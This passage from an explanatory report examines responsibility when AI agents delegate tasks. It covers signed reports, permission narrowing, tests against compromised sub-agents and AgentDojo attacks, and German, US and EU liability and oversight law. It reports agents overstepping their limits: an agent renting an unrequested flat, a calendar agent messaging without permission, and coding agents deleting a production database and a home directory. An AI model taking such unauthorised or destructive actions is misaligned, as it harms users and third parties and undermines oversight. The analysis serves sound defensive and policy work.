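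Monitoring is harder in a chain, because the main agent may have no contract with a sub-agent's sub-agent and no view of its work. The travel agent might also want to keep its suppliers secret. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that each agent check the one directly below it and send a signed report upwards. The main agent would check the travel agent's own work and confirm that the travel agent had properly checked the calendar agent's. The signature proves who wrote a report, but a careless agent can sign a wrong one, so the proposal also relies on outside parties to certify that agents are competent to check others.

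Each agent would be responsible for every task it accepted, including the parts it delegated. Because the user can't reasonably audit every agent in a long chain, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. In the Lisbon example, a firebreak before the calendar agent would probably have brought the question about the meeting back to the user.

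All this takes time and money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents should skip most of it for short, low-risk tasks. A single flight search would probably qualify.

### Passing on less authority

Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to give its sub-agents only the permissions that their part of the task needs. Ferreira makes this a formal rule, under which a sub-agent may do only what the delegating agent has permitted, so authority can shrink along a chain but never grow. If several parties set firm limits, a sub-agent may do only what all of them allow.

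The rule doesn't cover the colleague's agent, which gets its authority from the colleague and can move the meeting if the calendar agent asks. Ferreira answers that a request from someone with no authority over an agent is only information, which the agent should weigh on its own principal's behalf. The colleague's agent could weigh the request this way and still agree to Thursday.

Researchers have tested several systems that enforce such rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a prototype in 2,000 randomised scenarios with a compromised sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the full credentials. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested a system that reduces permissions and budgets as they are passed on. It also compares each request with earlier ones, because an agent can combine permitted actions to produce a forbidden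 result. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

In one of two defences that Xu and colleagues compared, each agent passed down a list of permissions that the next could narrow but not widen. This prevented every forbidden action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The delegating agents withheld too much because they couldn't foresee what their sub-agents would need.

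The other defence kept the user's original request outside the chain and had a separate agent check every action against it. This reduced forbidden actions for every model but didn't eliminate them, and it lowered task completion by only 1.6 points overall. The tests automatically approved any action that the checker referred to the user, so a careful user might have prevented more of them. On the Lisbon trip, such a check should have stopped the calendar agent's message, because the user had said to ask first. If the user had never mentioned meetings, the checker would have had to guess.

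## Dividing responsibility between supplier and user

Suppose the Lisbon agent finds a furnished flat near the venue and emails the owner to rent it for a month at 850 euros, because that costs less per night than a hotel. The user wanted three nights and never chose the flat. The supplier couldn't have foreseen this email among the millions its agents send. The agent wrote the email, but the owner can't sue a program that has no money and no legal standing.

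People usually hold someone responsible for what they chose to do, or at least for what they could have foreseen. But a capable agent makes choices that neither its user nor its supplier made, so each can blame the other.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Several people helped cause the email about the flat. The user left the request open, the supplier trained the model and wrote the harness, and the owner advertised a monthly price. This causal responsibility doesn't depend on what any of them knew.

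Blame depends on whether the user or the supplier had warning of what the agent might do. The user would deserve some blame if they had ignored a warning that the agent could sign rental agreements, and so would the supplier if its tests had shown the agent doing this. If neither had any warning, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

Legal liability is about whom a court would order to pay, which can be someone who is not to blame. Interface gives the example of a dog owner who took every reasonable precaution but still has to pay for a bite. Lawyers call this strict liability.

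There is also a duty to put things right. Whoever was to blame, the user is in the best position to apologise to the flat's owner and try to cancel, and only the supplier can change the harness so that the agent asks before it rents anything.

Unpredictability mainly weakens blame. It doesn't change who caused the harm, and it doesn't settle who should pay for it or repair it.

### Promises and damages under German law

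*Intelligente (Software-)Agenten* (Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg, 2014) examines how well German law can cope with agents that learn and solve problems in ways nobody programmed. Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg reject a suggestion by some legal writers to make such an agent an "ePerson" with its own rights and duties. They argue that Germany's constitution puts human dignity first, and that the law therefore places responsibility for actions on people. A company can be a legal person because people found and run it, and some of them remain answerable, whereas an agent has no founders, members or officers in this sense.

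The agent's promises must therefore count as someone else's. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that a declaration made through a computer system comes from the person using the system, not from the system itself. Its meaning depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, even if the system would process it differently. Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg thought the same principle should apply to agents. On that view, the flat's owner could treat an agent's clearly worded acceptance as the user's own, although a court might distinguish between a system that passes on a customer's choice and an agent that makes the choice.

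Damages are harder to claim than some other remedies in German law because they generally require intent or negligence. A customer can demand that a seller perform a contract properly even if the seller isn't at fault, and someone whose rights are being infringed can likewise demand that the infringement stop. If a company's employee carelessly botches a contract, the company is responsible for the employee's fault. But a software agent can't be at fault in the legal sense, so there is no fault for the company to be responsible for.

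Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg discuss a bank whose agent misjudges a customer's creditworthiness, although the program works exactly as its developers intended. They doubt that such a result counts as a defect. If the customer has a contract with the bank, the bank must prove that it wasn't at fault. They think the bank can avoid paying damages by showing that, given the state of the art, it could neither foresee nor prevent the loss. Without a contract, the injured person normally has to prove fault, which makes it even harder to recover damages.

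Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg wanted the law to require precautions based on how much influence each party has over the agent, and to make users and developers both fully liable for those precautions. They suggested official security recommendations for cloud services as possible models. In the Lisbon case, the user might have to answer for giving the agent a card with no spending limit, and the developer for a harness in which nobody could set one. But they didn't work out which precautions each degree of influence would require.

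They may also have been too ready to excuse an operator when an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. If everyone knows that agents sometimes do unexpected things, an operator can plan for surprises without knowing what they will be. It was foreseeable that a coding agent with access to an unrestricted token might delete something important, even though nobody could have predicted that one would delete PocketOS's database on a particular day in April 2026.

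### Designers' liability in the 1990s

Heckman and Wobbrock wrote *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (1999) about American law, mainly to warn designers. They noted that defences along the lines of "my agent did it" had not succeeded in court. They thought that users who couldn't blame the agent would probably blame its designer, because the users hadn't directly controlled what it did.

To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the designer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The designer must also have been able to foresee that kind of harm, though not its extent. Heckman and Wobbrock thought that harm caused by learning agents might often be unforeseeable. Each copy adapts to its own user, and no designer can foresee every adaptation, which might be enough to excuse the designer.

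Heckman and Wobbrock also expected courts to hold the designer responsible to the extent that users couldn't understand what the agent could do and how it would decide. These two predictions conflict, because an agent that adapts in ways its designer can't foresee will usually be hard for its user to understand too. They left it to the courts to decide how much such unpredictability should matter.

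A careless user could lose some or all of their compensation. If a court found the user 90% at fault for the 850-euro flat and the designer 10%, the user would recover 85 euros in some states. The user would recover nothing in states that deny compensation once the user's share of the fault passes a threshold, such as 50%.

American law also imposed strict liability for defective products, but the rule covered only tangible products, not services, and most states excluded purely financial losses. Heckman and Wobbrock thought a mass-marketed agent would probably count as a product, though no court had yet extended the rule to software.

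They advised designers never to give an agent the final say on a crucial decision, and to let agents decide only by clear standards, such as "Shut off power if speed exceeds 120 km/hour", rather than unclear ones, such as buying fabric "if it will look attractive". Agents now choose hotels by standards much more like the one for fabric, so a designer who followed this advice strictly would have to leave out much of what users now want.

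### Why the law of human agents doesn't quite fit

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and under the principal's control, the law generally holds the principal to agreements the agent makes within the agent's authority. The principal may also have to pay for harm the agent does in the course of the work. Interface gives the example of an electrician whose bad wiring causes a house fire and whose employer has to pay the homeowners. This liability depends on the employer having effective control over how the electrician works.

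The user of a software agent has only part of that control. The user sets the task and grants the permissions, but the supplier trained the model and can replace it overnight. Similarly, if another company could retrain an employer's electricians without telling the employer, there would be less reason to make the employer pay and more reason to make that company pay.

An electrician also has reasons to be careful, because they can lose their job or end up in court. The law can't give a program such reasons, so it has to give them to the people who build and use the program. Finally, a careless electrician makes mistakes in one house at a time, while a faulty model may make the same mistake for thousands of customers. The supplier may be able to see a pattern in these accidents that customers can't see from their own.

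### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

An invented example shows why it can matter who pays. An agent causes each user an average of 20 euros of harm a year. The supplier can halve this by spending 5 euros per user, perhaps on a harness that stops the agent from signing contracts without permission. Users can also halve it by checking the agent's work, but this takes attention that they value at 30 euros.

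| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| The supplier | 5 euros | 10 euros | 15 euros |
| The user | 30 euros | 10 euros | 40 euros |
| Both | 35 euros | 5 euros | 40 euros |

If users bear the losses, they won't spend 30 euros' worth of attention to avoid 10 euros of harm. The supplier has no direct reason to spend 5 euros to avoid it either, because it pays for none of the harm, so the total cost per user stays at 20 euros. If the supplier has to compensate users, it saves 10 euros by spending 5, and the total falls to 15. With 10 million users, that saves 50 million euros a year. Even if the supplier raises its price by the full 15 euros, each user is still 5 euros better off.

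Liability would be unnecessary for this if users knew which agents were safer, because they could pay 5 euros more for a safer one. But users learn little about rare failures from their own experience.

Heckman and Wobbrock describe a common test of reasonable care, which compares the probability and size of an injury with the burden of preventing it. By this test, a supplier that won't spend 5 euros to prevent 10 euros of harm is negligent, but a user who won't spend 30 isn't. A negligence rule would therefore lead the supplier to take the precaution, as strict liability would. Users would bear the remaining 10 euros of harm under the negligence rule, whereas the supplier would pay for it under strict liability. The total cost, including the precaution, is 15 euros under both rules.

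The answer changes if the user has an easy precaution. Suppose they could halve the harm by ticking a box that forbids rentals, which takes 3 euros' worth of attention. The total would fall from 15 euros to 13, but a user whom the supplier fully compensates has no reason to tick the box. Reducing compensation for users who skip an easy precaution would solve this, as long as the precaution really is easy, which checking everything an agent does is not.

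### Arrangements for sharing the loss

Making users bear the whole loss keeps agents cheap and encourages people to think before they connect a bank card to one. Users also know things the supplier doesn't, such as which email would lose them a client. But they can't inspect or retrain the model, and one mistake may cost more than they can afford. The rule also doesn't help other people harmed by the agent much if the user has no money to compensate them.

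Interface would use its five levels of autonomy to divide liability. Users would generally be liable at the first three levels, where they are more clearly in charge, and developers would take on more liability at the top two. This follows the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for how a car drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer answers for any offences. Interface would often hold the companies behind the model and the harness jointly responsible, because an injured person can hardly tell which of them made the mistake.

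The main argument for this is that it puts the cost on those who can do something about the harm. It would also give developers a reason to build in approval steps, logs and emergency stops. Interface acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison with cars. A car does a much narrower job than a general-purpose agent. British regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but there is no such approval for agents. The Act was also very new when Interface wrote in April 2025, so there was little evidence of how well it worked.

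Interface also warns that people may use very autonomous agents carelessly if they expect someone else to pay, and says neither side should escape liability completely. Users can often change an agent's autonomy. If liability simply followed control, users could reduce theirs by turning on automatic approval, and suppliers could reduce theirs by adding requests for approval that hardly anyone reads. To avoid both, a court would have to consider how much control an ordinary user could realistically have kept. Interface similarly recommends asking how a reasonable average person would interact with the system.

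Contracts can divide the duties more precisely. A company that buys an agent could agree to keep backups and limit the agent's permissions, while the supplier agrees to keep logs and give notice before changing the model. This works best when both companies can negotiate. Private users usually have to accept the supplier's terms, and Interface notes that even businesses that build on another company's model often bear an unfair share of the legal burden. A contract also can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. For example, the drivers who arrived to collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion had no part in any agreement about the coding agent.

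Insurance helps with losses that are rare but large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20,000 euros has the same average cost as a certain loss of 20 euros, but most people would find the risk much harder to bear. Interface proposes that an insurer should pay the injured person promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as British law provides for self-driving cars. The injured person then doesn't have to wait while the companies argue.

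Insurers need to estimate how often agents fail, but past failure rates may not predict future ones after the supplier changes the model. A faulty update could also produce claims from a large share of customers in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. Insured customers may take less care, unless the insurer charges more for risky settings or makes them bear part of each loss.

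None of these arrangements works well without records. A log can show whether the user approved the rental or the agent ignored an instruction to ask, which are very different cases. Interface recommends recording an agent's decisions and any points where it hands control back to a person. The drawback is privacy, because a full record of the Lisbon trip could include much of the user's mailbox. Records also don't compensate anyone, and they may show what an agent did but not why.

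Incident reports from other users also matter legally, because they make similar harm easier to foresee. After the reports about PocketOS, a supplier would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a coding agent to delete live data.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and answers some of the questions Kirn and Müller-Hengstenberg raised. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the EU market after a 24-month transition. Agents already on sale therefore seem to stay under the old rules until their suppliers substantially modify them, which can happen through a software update or an AI system's continued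 learning.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a business. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can legitimately expect, and a supplier can't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

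According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The preamble guides courts and doesn't create this duty by itself, but Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

A manufacturer could traditionally defend itself by showing that a product was sound when it left the factory. This defence is much harder to use for agents, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It remains liable for defects that its updates or learning algorithms introduce later. If a faulty model makes a software travel agent defective, the injured person can claim from both the model's developer and the company that built the product around it.

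The European Parliament and Council also made defects easier to prove. Courts should presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose required evidence, or if the product lacks logs that the law requires. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works inside.

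Suppliers aren't liable if they can prove that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available, while they controlled the product, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. A supplier that keeps updating an agent still controls it after release, so proving that the defect was undiscoverable at launch won't be enough. Courts can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent, for example by failing to install a safety update. But suppliers can't use their terms of service to exclude their liability.

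The directive's biggest limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Only private individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data that they don't use for work. Financial loss on its own doesn't count, so the user couldn't claim for the rent on an unwanted flat or a ticket for the wrong week. PocketOS couldn't have claimed either, because it is a company that lost business data. The user whose home directory a Codex sub-agent deleted might have had a claim for private files that cost money to recover or couldn't be recovered. Liability for most of what can go wrong with a travel-booking agent therefore still depends on national contract and negligence law, where fault matters more.

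### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate people for it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This should at least rule out agents that nobody can stop, although tired people may still oversee a system poorly.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect. Under the amended *Article 113*, the oversight rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already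 covered by certain EU safety laws. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

High-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement, so an agent that only books trips probably won't have to meet Article 14 even then. But users can give a general-purpose agent new kinds of tasks at any time. If the Lisbon user's employer had the same agent rank job applicants, the agent could become a high-risk system through a use its supplier never planned for.
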